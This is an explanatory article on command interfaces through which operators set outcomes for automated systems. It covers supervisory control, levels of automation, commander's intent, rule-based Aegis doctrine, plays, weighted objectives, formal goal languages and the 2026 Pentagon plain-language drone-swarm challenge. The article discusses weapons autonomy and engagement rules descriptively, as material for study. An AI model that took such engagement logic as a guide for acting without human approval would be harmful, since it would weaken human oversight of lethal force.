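# Command-and-control interfaces for operators who set the outcomes that automated systems pursue

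## What is an outcome-setting command interface, and where did the idea come from?

An outcome-setting command interface is a control station where a person, called the operator, tells an automated system what result to achieve and lets it work out the steps. The desired outcome is the state of the world the operator wants, and constraints are the limits the system must respect in pursuing it, such as a forbidden area or a deadline. Armed forces use these interfaces to direct groups of drones and, in the American Maven Smart System, to manage targeting. The panels that run automated influence campaigns work in a similar way. The design comes from engineering research of the 1960s and 1970s on remotely controlled machines and from a much older military practice of ordering results rather than methods.

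### Watching a coastline

Suppose a coastguard officer wants sixty kilometres of shore watched until dawn. She draws the stretch on a map, asks for a report of any boat heading for land, and marks an airport's approach path as closed to drones. Software divides the shore into sectors, assigns each one to a drone with enough battery and a suitable camera, schedules flights home to recharge, and redraws the sectors if a drone fails. The officer reviews the plan, approves it and monitors the operation.

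Steering each drone by hand would take a crew for every aircraft, with one person flying and another pointing the camera, and the crews would have to keep talking to each other to keep the shore covered. Autopilots that follow a route of map points do the flying, but the operator must still plan the routes. With twelve drones, she must draw twelve routes and notice for herself if two of them leave a gap.

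Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, describe a US Department of Defense plan to turn the operator of one vehicle on one mission into the manager of many. One person with a suite of automation would do the work that two or three people did at the time, and would monitor mission goals and their status instead of vehicles and sensors. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and concluded that the displays then in use already fell short of what operators needed and would probably serve supervisors no better. More recent research has focused on how operators give orders. The US Army's JUDI project uses statistical classifiers to infer a soldier's intent from speech in a two-way conversation with a robot, according to *Team Players*, a February 2026 trade article from Maritime Magazines.

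### Supervisory control

Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control, a concept that goes back to Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A machine runs the control loop, which means it repeatedly measures something, compares it with a target and corrects it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A person sets the machine's goals, monitors it and intervenes. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan add in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that the person interacts with the computer only intermittently.

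One early application of the idea was in remotely operated underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control these vehicles' arms and sensors. Divers were near the limit of safe depth, remote arms were clumsy, and nobody could yet build a robot able to do an unfamiliar job alone. But a modest computer could take over short, predictable parts of the work and then return control to the operator.

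SUPERMAN, an experimental system at Sheridan's laboratory in the late 1970s, shows how far this went. To have a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a grip, a half turn and a small pull. If the arm then sensed more than a set force, the nut was still on and the program repeated these steps; otherwise, the nut was free. The operator could join this routine to another that dropped the nut in a box, and save the pair under one button. Pressing the button amounted to asking for a result, but a person had to specify every step first. In the coastline example, the planning software does that work.

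Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, diagrammed the general scheme with two kinds of computer. One exchanges information with the operator in terms suited to people. The other kind, of which there may be many, is located with the machines and runs the fast control loops. Communication between the two kinds is usually limited, because the link is slow or low-bandwidth or because one station must divide its time among many machines. A control room supervising twelve drones over water fits this scheme.

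Sheridan also described what remains for the person to do. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, give the five functions from his later work, in the order in which they normally occur:

- plan the course of action before the automation starts;
- teach the machine, that is, instruct it to do the task in a particular way;
- monitor the machine to see that things go as planned;
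- intervene to adjust or correct it when they do not;
- learn from the result, so that the next plan is better.

His 1984 list had six functions because it counted noticing that the machine had failed or finished as a separate one. Chen and colleagues point out that how much an operator has to monitor and intervene depends on how well she planned the task and instructed the machine. For example, an officer who forgets to close the airport's approach path to drones will have to spend the night directing them out of it.

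### Levels, stages and the loop

Supervisory control ranges from a machine that only lists options to one that acts and reports afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank divided this range into ten levels, with the machine doing more at each level. The table shows four of them, using the coastline watch as an example. The wording is close to Chen and colleagues' adaptation of a version published in 2000.

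| Level | Division of work | In the coastline watch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives | The software lists the workable patrol plans and the officer picks one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The software presents one plan and the drones wait for her consent |
| 6 | The operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts | The drones launch after a minute unless she stops them |
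| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator | The drones launch whatever she does |

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale but differ greatly in practice. At level 5, called management by consent, the system acts only after the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. Military and policy writers tend to describe the same difference by calling a person "in the loop" when the system needs approval to act, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while someone who can stop it watches. Writers use both phrases loosely, and "on the loop" sometimes includes a person who learns of an action only after it has begun, so it is safer to ask which level applies to a particular action.

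The Patriot air-defence missile system has both modes. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In its automatic mode, the operator is on the loop and has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, according to Cummings and colleagues, who report that crews typically left the system in automatic. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues attribute the accidents partly to the automatic mode, because 15 seconds was too short to sort out the false targets that nearby Patriot radars produced on the screen, or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

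A single number for a whole system can't show that some parts of its work are more automated than others. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The coastguard's drones might film the water with no human help and sort fishing boats from dinghies with almost none, but wait for the officer's consent before one of them leaves its sector to follow a boat.

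Experiments suggest that the choice of stage matters. In the dynamic control task of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people who generated options jointly with the computer did significantly worse than people or the computer working alone. When the computer took over selecting among options, operators had less work and understood the situation better, but results improved only slightly. It is uncertain how far such findings apply to real control rooms. In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of levels and stages may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move on from artificial laboratory tasks.

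Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues make a more basic criticism in *Coactive Design*. They argue that supervisory control and the level scales both treat design as a matter of deciding who gets which task, and so neglect how much person and machine depend on each other during the work. For example, if an operator needs to know a robot's status, the robot must be built to report it, and if a person could help with navigation, the navigation software must be able to accept outside guidance. An officer who knows that fog is rolling in from the north can't pass that information to a drone that can only obey or abort. The levels remain a convenient shorthand for who has authority over an action, but the rest of the design needs other tools.

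### Commander's intent

Engineers approached the problem by starting with the machine, but armies had long had to word orders for people who would be out of reach when the plan went wrong. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0*, briefly describes Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, and *Auftragstaktik*, the German practice of giving subordinates a mission and letting them choose the method. The American version, called mission command, centres on the commander's intent.

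*The Science and Art of Command* (From the Green Notebook, 2022) quotes the Army's definition of commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It is meant to let subordinates pursue the commander's "desired results without further orders", even when events don't go as planned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise want leaders to focus their orders on the operation's purpose and leave out the details of how to perform each task.

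The case for this is practical, because no commander has the knowledge or time to make every decision in a battle. Routes turn out to be impassable and supplies run down faster than expected, as The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)* explains, and the people on the spot often understand the situation better than their superiors do. The same reasoning favours a planner that can reassign drones without an operator's approval.

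The subordinate's role is harder to transfer to a machine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rely on trust, initiative, judgment and creativity in the people who receive the order. The Army's seven principles of mission command, listed by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, include competence and shared understanding. Mission command is hard to sustain even among people, and the same page cites an Army leader, Townsend, as saying that many soldiers find it confusing or insincere. When the subordinate is a machine, designers have to substitute something for each of these human qualities or do without it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* holds that present systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately, and concludes that human command must be able to redirect or stop action at every level.

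That is a sweeping claim about a technology that changes quickly, and it probably holds for some systems more than for others. The coastline example shows the kind of gap it refers to. A sergeant who knows that the police must be able to meet any boat that lands will send people down to the beaches when fog comes in. A planner that has only drones, and whose goal is the share of the shore under camera, will fly its pattern through the fog and show the officer full coverage. The officer has to put the purpose of the watch into the planner's goal in a form it can use, or keep that purpose in mind herself and be ready to step in.

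### The parts of a control centre

Six parts recur in control centres of this kind, whatever the machines at the other end.

- Goal entry is the map, form or text box in which the operator states the desired outcome and its constraints.
- The planner turns that statement into tasks and assigns them to particular machines.
- The approval step holds a plan, or a single action within it, until the operator consents or the time for a veto runs out.
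- The monitoring display shows how close the outcome is and what the machines are doing to reach it.
- The means of intervention let the operator change the goal, take over one machine or stop them all.
- The audit log stores what the system showed, what the operator did, and when.

Sheridan's functions correspond fairly well to these parts. The operator plans and teaches through goal entry, and can learn from the log what went wrong last time. The ten levels apply to the approval step, which disappears above level 6. The log is also useful outside the control room for accountability, which Cummings and colleagues count among the ten main difficulties of supervisory control in networked military operations.

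### Bainbridge's ironies

The human operator is the weak point of this arrangement. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about chemical and power plants but includes some examples from aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such jobs go wrong. She observed that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet leave the operator every task they could not think how to automate. The operator still has to handle the rare, hard cases, but loses the practice needed to do so.

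Operators lose three things when they stop controlling a process by hand. Manual skill fades without use, so a once expert operator who takes over may make the process swing around its target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because it comes from acting and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also lose their sense of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over in a hurry does not have that time. This last loss may be the worst of the three for an operator who only states outcomes, because she did not choose the steps she would need to understand.

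Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Automatic alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Plants had tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a written log, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a modern audit log can prove that an operator clicked "approve" but not that she read the plan.

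Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to approve a computer's decisions. Managers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, and then ask a person to confirm that it decides correctly. No one can check such decisions in real time against the rules that produced them, so the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is unclear what the operator can base that judgment on. Bainbridge argued that if people must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

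*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies and some anecdotes. Later experiments support at least its argument about skill. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Manzey and others in which people diagnosed faults with automated help in a simulated control task. Those who had worked with the highest level of automation performed worse when they had to return to manual control, and the experimenters recommended medium levels of automation wherever operators need to keep their manual skills.

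Bainbridge recommended that operators stay in practice by controlling the system by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that suggestion was "laughable", by using a simulator. Operators can rehearse on a simulator only the faults that somebody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for unfamiliar ones. She expected the most successful systems, whose operators hardly ever have to step in, to need the most investment in training.

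## In what structured forms can an operator state a desired outcome?

An operator can state a desired outcome as a rule, a named play, a set of weights, or an explicit goal in a formal language. Each form restricts what she can say so that software can act on the order without having to infer its meaning. Plain-language orders remove most of that restriction, so the software has to infer what she means.

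Wood, Zaientz and colleagues (2004) explain in *An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control* that experienced soldiers can turn a statement of intent into a plan, but that this step is hard to automate. People who commanded robots therefore had to specify every detail, and do so again whenever the plan changed. With structured forms, somebody writes the rule or builds the play beforehand, and the operator adds only what the situation requires.

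### Rules and thresholds

The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. A crew under missile attack can't give a separate order for each target, so it enters many of its decisions beforehand as doctrine statements. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, these statements set parameters for the programs that run the radar, the weapons and the ship's command-and-decision system. They also define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions.

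A doctrine statement works like an if-then rule. Its conditions refer to things that the ship can measure or look up, such as a target's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its reply to an electronic identification signal. A simplified statement, with invented numbers, might read:

> If a track is unidentified, outside every civil airway, within 30 kilometres and closing on the ship at more than 250 metres per second, engage it.

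The computer compares each radar track with the conditions and starts the action when a track meets all of them. At 250 metres per second, a target covers 30 kilometres in two minutes. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers that distance in about 30 seconds, which leaves little time for discussion.

The crew also chooses how much the system may do alone. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, writes that Aegis has four levels of autonomy, which a commander mixes according to the expected threat and the ship's location. People direct each engagement at the most manual level, while at the most automatic level the system fires at whatever meets the conditions. A captain could allow automatic fire at low, fast missiles but require consent for anything that might be an aircraft. The Ship Self-Defense System, which the Navy developed for ships without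 Aegis, offers a similar choice. It either recommends an engagement to the operator or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and launches decoys by itself (*Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*).

A rule is weak because it specifies a trigger and a reaction but not the outcome. The captain wants to keep the ship safe without killing friendly forces or bystanders. Under the invented statement above, the computer would ignore a missile at 240 metres per second and engage a friendly jet flying home fast with a broken transponder. It would be applying the rule correctly both times, with no way to detect that the rule no longer serves the captain's purpose.

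A setting can also be wrong for the situation that arises. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) imagines a US destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to require an operator's permission, as is normal in peacetime, and has used a key switch to disable the missile launchers. By the time the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and the ship's defensive missiles launch too late. Montgomery uses this fictional scenario to argue for more trust in automation, but she also acknowledges that an accidental launch in those waters could look to China like an attack. The crew has to choose a setting before it knows which danger it will face.

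Rules also take a lot of skill and work to maintain. If one rule protects everything inside an airway and another engages everything low and fast, someone must know which takes precedence for a low, fast track in the airway. Filipoff points out in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that frequent software updates force navies to retrain their crews regularly, and that scripted exercises can hide a decline in technical competence. Even a well-written rule doesn't prevent a crew from misjudging a target, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes did with an Iranian airliner in 1988.

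### Plays

A play is a named, pre-built plan template that starts when the operator calls it, unlike a rule, which is triggered by an event. The best-known design for using plays is Playbook, which Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described in 2007. They took the idea from sports teams, where a captain can start a complicated manoeuvre with a few words because every player has already learned it.

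Playbook depends on a model of tasks that the operator and the planning software share. The model is a tree, with broad tasks at the top and their component steps below. For the coastguard officer in the earlier example, "watch the shore" might divide into launching drones, patrolling sectors, relieving a drone whose battery is low, and flying home. She can call the top task and leave the rest to the planner, or she can go further down the tree and insist that a particular drone take the harbour, or that no drone use the northern landing site. The planner fills in whatever she left open and checks whether there are enough aircraft, fuel and time. If there aren't, it reports that no plan meets her instructions.

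Miller and Parasuraman argued that, for a given level of competence in the whole system, handing more decisions to the machine reduces the operator's workload but makes the machine's behaviour less predictable to her. Delegation lets her choose the balance between workload and predictability for each task. On a quiet night when she cares about the harbour, she can specify the harbour part of the plan in detail. When three boats appear at once, she can call a play and accept the planner's choices.

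Parasuraman, Miller and others tested the idea with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. In three experiments, participants directed up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, whose posture could be offensive, defensive or mixed. They could steer robots by setting points on the map, call automated plays such as patrolling a border, or use both methods. Participants succeeded in more missions and finished faster when they could use both methods than when the experimenters restricted them to one. This supports the part of the design that lets an operator steer robots directly as well as call plays. It is weaker evidence for plays in real operations, because capture the flag has few useful manoeuvres and everybody agrees on what counts as winning.

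The US military's IMPACT project, led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, built a larger play menu in the 2010s. A single operator defended a simulated military base with about a dozen unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. To have something inspected, she chose a play by mouse, touch or voice and gave a location. She could add details such as the task's priority, the weather or the size of the object to look for. The software proposed a vehicle and a route, which she could accept, change or reject in favor of another proposal. Researchers also used IMPACT to test how much of its reasoning the software should display.

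Weapon systems can use similar commands. CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let one person supervise a group of cooperating drones. As Davidovic describes it, drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the operator gives orders such as "orbit here" or "search and destroy within this area". The drones find possible targets and prompt the operator to confirm them, then prompt again for permission to fire. The operator therefore exerts control at three points, but the search area set in the first order determines which targets can reach the other two.

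Plays fail when none of them covers the situation. If smugglers start landing swimmers from a ship offshore, the officer may have plays for watching a beach and for following a boat but none for this, so she has to improvise with low-level commands when she has the least time. A familiar name can also mislead her. She may call "blockade" expecting the vehicles to stop a boat, when the template only has them sit across the channel. Several plays may also need the same vehicles, and then someone must decide which play has priority.

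### Weighted objectives

Planning software often finds many ways to carry out a play. So that it can choose one, designers commonly give each objective a weight, a number that expresses how much the objective counts. The software uses these weights to score every option and picks the best.

Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, present a prototype in which the operator never sees a number. A robot must cross a map with obstacles and enemies, and three adverbs describe how it may travel. "Quickly" favours the shortest route, "stealthily" keeps away from the enemy, and "efficiently" saves fuel. Each adverb has a colour, and the operator mixes the colours on an "adverb palette". Red alone gives the shortest path, green alone gives the stealthiest, and a brown mixture gives a compromise between them. The shares of red, green and blue must add up to one, so giving one objective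 more weight leaves less for the others.

The interface shows nine candidate paths on the map before the robot leaves. Each is the best the planner can find for one mixture, so the operator can see what a preference produces before committing to it. The robot can compute a new path in under two seconds if the enemy moves. Shaikh and Goodrich propose three events that should prompt the operator to consider a new path: a regular interval has passed, the current path no longer matches the mixture she chose, or a better path has opened on the other side of an obstacle. She can also pause the robot at any time.

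The arithmetic underneath is simple, and it shows how much power the weight has. Suppose that a planner has found two routes for a patrol. Route A covers 0.9 of the area at a risk of 0.4, and route B covers 0.7 at a risk of 0.1. The planner uses this formula:

score = coverage − *w* × risk

Here *w* is the weight on risk.

| Weight on risk | Score of route A | Score of route B | Planner's choice |
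|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 | A |
| about 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.9 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.7 − 0.10 = 0.60 | B |

The two routes score equally when 0.9 − 0.4*w* = 0.7 − 0.1*w*, so 0.2 = 0.3*w* and *w* is two thirds. Route A offers 0.2 more coverage but 0.3 more risk, so the patrol takes it only if whoever sets *w* chooses a value below two thirds.

That person may not realise it. On many screens, *w* would be a slider marked "caution" or a default that an engineer picked months earlier. Moving the slider from 0.6 to 0.7 switches the patrol from route A to route B and gives up 0.2 of the coverage, while moving it from 0.7 to 1 does not change the route, and the operator cannot tell this from the slider. Small errors in the inputs can also switch the route. At a weight of 0.6, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.64, but if A's risk were 0.45 instead of 0.4,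 its score would fall to 0.63 and B would be chosen.

Weights can also rule out a reasonable compromise. A route C with coverage of 0.78 and risk of 0.24 would be safer than A and cover more than B, so a sensible officer might well prefer it. But no value of *w* selects it. A scores higher than C when *w* is below two thirds, and B does when *w* is above. At exactly two thirds, C scores 0.62 and the other two score 0.63. A planner that adds up weighted scores can only recommend options at the outer edge of the trade-off, so it passes over compromises that lie slightly inside.

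A constraint solves this problem. If the operator asks for the greatest coverage with a risk of no more than 0.25, the planner discards A and chooses C. The limit is also easier to discuss than a weight because, if someone has defined the scale, a commander can say what a risk of 0.25 means for a crew or an aircraft. However, the planner would also discard a route with full coverage and a risk of 0.26, and the operator wouldn't know about it unless the planner showed her the near misses.

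### Formal languages and explicit goals

None of these forms includes the desired result in the order. Spacecraft engineers had a strong reason to include it, because a probe may be out of contact for hours and its controllers traditionally sent it a sequence of timed commands. If a rover's wheels slip, the sequence continues as though the rover had arrived.

GSAW's *Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations*, a set of slides from a working group chaired by Daniel Dvorak of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes the alternative. A goal is an explicit, verifiable statement of what the operator or customer wants to happen, and it is sent to the spacecraft in the uplink. For example, the operator asks for rover N to be at position x, y, and the rover chooses how to get there and reports when it has arrived. Goals include flight rules and other limits as well as activities, so the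 software handles "stay above this battery charge" in the same way as "be at x, y".

Engineers at JPL defined a goal more strictly as a constraint on the value of a state over an interval of time. "Be at x, y" becomes "the rover's position is within one metre of x, y from 14:00 to 14:20". Software can test that statement against the rover's estimated position, but it can't test "drive forward for 40 seconds" that way. The coastguard officer's order might become "between 21:00 and 06:00, a camera passes over every point of this shore at least once every fifteen minutes".

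GSAW claims several advantages for this. Plans can be checked more rigorously, the system can respond to faults locally because it monitors results, and goals are easier to read than command sequences or rule bases. These are the hopes of people who wanted a standard, and their own agenda included barriers to adoption. An earlier test in space gave these claims some support, but it also showed that correct goals don't protect a mission from software faults. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent software took control of the Deep Space 1 probe, received goals from the ground and made its own plans on board. The goals were sound, but a timing fault between parts of the program stopped it from shutting down the ion engine as planned, and controllers on the ground had to intervene. The software later completed its test objectives.

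Armies needed a formal language for a different reason. Their orders have to pass between headquarters, simulators and, increasingly, robots that different countries have built. Coalition battle management language expresses an order as fields that answer who, what, where, when and why. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved it as a standard in 2014 and approved a successor, C2SIM, in 2020. C2SIM defines the terms and the relations between them, so that a command system and a simulator from different suppliers can exchange the same order. The coastline watch would look something like this:

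| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Drone group 2 |
| What | Observe |
| Where | The shore between two map points |
| When | 21:00 to 06:00 |
| Why | So that the police can meet any boat that lands |

Software can check the first four entries against a list of units, a task vocabulary, a map and a clock. The "why" entry holds the commander's intent, but it is harder to use unless it points to another task in the same plan. Even with a shared vocabulary, two systems may accept the task "secure" but carry it out differently, one by circling a building and the other by parking at its door.

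Readability matters for legal as well as practical reasons. According to a Naval Postgraduate School presentation on maritime robots, naval forces can only command mission orders that legally culpable humans can understand and that robots can then execute reliably and safely. By that standard, an order in a formal language is unacceptable if no officer can read it, even if a robot can execute it perfectly.

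McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, propose a language called RECITAL that combines rules of engagement, commander's intent and transfer of authority in one structure. Organisations usually communicate the three separately, which McDermott and Folds consider a common cause of failure. For intent, they use a scheme by Gustavsson and others that covers the purpose of the order, key actions, the desired end state and "expressives" that convey further intent, such as urgency.

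McDermott and Folds illustrate the three parts with a Tesla. A driver who turns on automatic lane changes and switches off the request for confirmation has transferred authority to the car. The driver states an intent about how aggressively the car should overtake by selecting a setting such as "mild" or "Mad Max". The rules are in the manual. A driver can therefore hand over the steering in one menu, define the style in another and never read the limits, a separation that RECITAL aims to prevent. The navigation app Waze handles the transfer better. Choosing a route and pressing "start" gives the app authority over the route, and when an accident blocks the road, the app offers the decision back to the driver with as much detail as the driver wants. RECITAL is a conceptual model with a prototype interface, and McDermott and Folds acknowledge that its effectiveness still needs research.

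How the work is done can matter as much as the result. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, found much research on what operators intend to do but little on how they want it done. The two main parts of his framework are a hierarchy of quality goals, which ranks the qualities the operator wants from the work, and a list of constraints on its execution. Early in the night, the coastguard officer might rank unbroken coverage above quick reports, then reverse the order once a boat appears.

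Schneider wants software to estimate such a list so that operators don't have to update it by hand. In a study with simulated remotely piloted aircraft, operators ranked their quality goals while disturbances changed the situation, and an algorithm predicted their rankings with what he calls heuristically acceptable accuracy. He concludes that real-time estimation is potentially feasible. The result is modest, but it is relevant to a defect of older "associate" systems, which inferred a pilot's goals and acted to support them. Their model of intent was hidden in a network of probabilities, so the pilot could hardly correct it when it was wrong. An explicit ranking can be shown on a screen, but the operator still has to look at it, because an estimated preference becomes an order only when she agrees to it.

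A ranking also holds less information than a weight. If coverage ranks above risk and the planner applies the order strictly, it will choose route A over route B even if A offers only 0.01 more coverage at twice the danger. The constraint list has to rule out such cases.

### Comparing the forms

The entries below are judgements based on how each form works and the cases above, not measurements.

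| Form | Precision | Speed of entry | Training needed | Ease of checking what the operator ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | Exact about the trigger and reaction, but the outcome is missing | Slow to write, immediate once active | High, especially where rules interact | Good for one rule, poor for a large set |
| Plays | As exact as the template and the operator's additions | A few seconds | Low for calling a play, higher for adjusting one | Good if the operator knows what the template contains |
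| Weighted objectives | Exact as a number, vague as an instruction | A few seconds | Low for moving a slider, high for choosing a sound weight | Poor from the weight alone, better with the rejected options on screen |
| Formal goals and orders | Exact about the outcome, where someone can define it measurably | Slow by hand, faster through a form | High for authors, moderate for readers | Good, because a reader can compare the goal with the recorded result |

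Orders that are quicker to enter are harder to check because someone else decided more of their content earlier. A play hides its designer's choices, and a slider hides those of whoever defined the score. Formal goals show the reader more of the order, but an officer who has to write one while a boat approaches the beach may prefer the play.

Practical systems can combine these forms. The coastguard officer could call a play to start the watch, add a constraint to keep drones out of the approach path, and rely on a rule that sends home any drone with a low battery. If she also stated a coverage goal, she could check the result against it in the morning. The planner's weights need the most care in the audit log. A record that *w* was 0.7 is of little use unless the log also includes the routes the planner compared, their scores, and the name of the person who set it.

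## Can plain language serve as the command interface?

Operators can enter orders in plain language if software turns each order into a plan built from known actions and the operator checks that plan before the machines move. Plain language isn't yet reliable enough without those checks. In tests published in 2026, language models produced well-formed plans for most written orders but misread many spoken ones. Nearly all of this testing used simulated robots or synthetic speech. The US military has started a large competition to build a plain-language command interface.

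### The Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy opened a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. This is software that turns one operator's order into coordinated tasks for many different machines. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in prizes, expected to make several awards, and gave companies until 25 January to apply.

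The sponsors were short of both drones and people. US commanders can't spare a soldier for every drone, though Ukrainian units do, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. The Navy had tested groups of robots for more than a decade, but one series of trials put about a dozen boats through very simple manoeuvres, and the manoeuvres in another were choreographed.

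Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted operators to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also wanted the human always to understand what the system was doing and why. Doing both is hard, because when the software infers more from a freely phrased order, the operator needs to see more of that inference.

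The competition runs in sprints of increasing difficulty. A company that fails one sprint drops out, and no company can join after the first. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes DIU guidance that required entrants to start testing within ten days of selection and scheduled the later stages over about six months. According to the news site NextGen Defense, entrants supply only software, which must work with existing military vehicles after minimal modification.

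The guidance includes two sample orders, one much harder for software to interpret than the other. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" uses numbered vehicles and a standard formation, so the software has little to work out beyond spacing and heading. The harder order tells vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo, so the software has to determine what counts as a threat. The order also leaves out what the vehicles should do once a threat has crossed, which a sergeant would probably know from the briefing.

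DIU expected the radio links to fail at times and warned that the software might eventually have to run without the cloud. It therefore asked for a realistic display of communications to prevent "false assumptions of control". For example, an operator who tells a boat behind a headland to stop needs to see that the boat hasn't received the order.

Several large AI companies took an interest in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined two of the selected defence companies, and that its technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not fly the drones or choose targets. But translating commands is not fully separate from choosing targets, because an instruction that sets the search area also limits the possible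 targets, as in DARPA's CODE programme. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also competed, and Anthropic submitted a proposal (Bloomberg, *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech*, 2026; Bloomberg, *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, 2026). Google's entry succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

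Ten months after the launch, the sponsors had not published any results. On 19 November 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, announced that the programme had advanced and that the department would release the results when the challenge was complete. The announcement, relayed in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), describes what evaluators looked for but gives no success rates. The trade site ExecutiveGov adds that the evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload.

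Max Strasiser, the official who spoke for the programme in November, is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, which the Pentagon created in September to adopt autonomous systems faster. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, he and Owen West promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Until the Pentagon releases its results, outsiders can't tell whether any orchestrator meets that standard.

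### From a sentence to a plan

Suppose an officer says: "Watch the strait, stay out of the fishing zone, and report within ten minutes." The site AI Spectrum India uses a similar order to explain the challenge, and describes the desired output as valid, logged and auditable commands. Software usually gets there in six steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the officer's voice into text. If she types, the process starts at step 2.
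2. A language model receives the text, along with a list of actions that the machines can perform and conditions that they can detect.
3. The model writes a structured plan from the entries on that list.
4. A conventional program called a parser checks the plan's format and rejects any action that isn't on the list.
5. The interface reads the plan back to the officer, in words or on a map, and she approves or corrects it.
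6. The machines carry out the plan and report.

The structured plan is often a behaviour tree, a branching arrangement of conditions and actions that a machine works through again and again while it operates. Two kinds of branching point do most of the work. A sequence runs its branches in order and stops if one of them fails. A fallback tries its branches in order and stops as soon as one succeeds. For the officer's order, each drone might have a fallback with three branches:

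- If the battery is low, fly home.
- If the camera shows a boat that the drone hasn't reported, report it.
- Fly the next leg of the patrol.

The first two branches are sequences, each with a condition followed by an action. When the battery is full, the first condition fails and the drone goes on to the second branch.

The drone has to avoid the fishing zone during all three activities, so the zone belongs in the route planner as a constraint on every flight, rather than in the tree as a branch. If the language model applied the constraint only to the patrol, the parser would still accept the tree, and a drone with a low battery might fly home over the fishing boats.

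Most of the order's words need resolving before anyone can write the tree:

| Words | Possible meanings | What could settle them |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Film without a break, or pass over at intervals | A default for this type of task |
| The strait | The whole channel, or only the shipping lane | An outline on the map |
| Stay out of | Applies to boats only, or to aircraft as well | A rule for each type of vehicle |
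| The fishing zone | The area on the chart, or wherever people are fishing tonight | A named area in a database |
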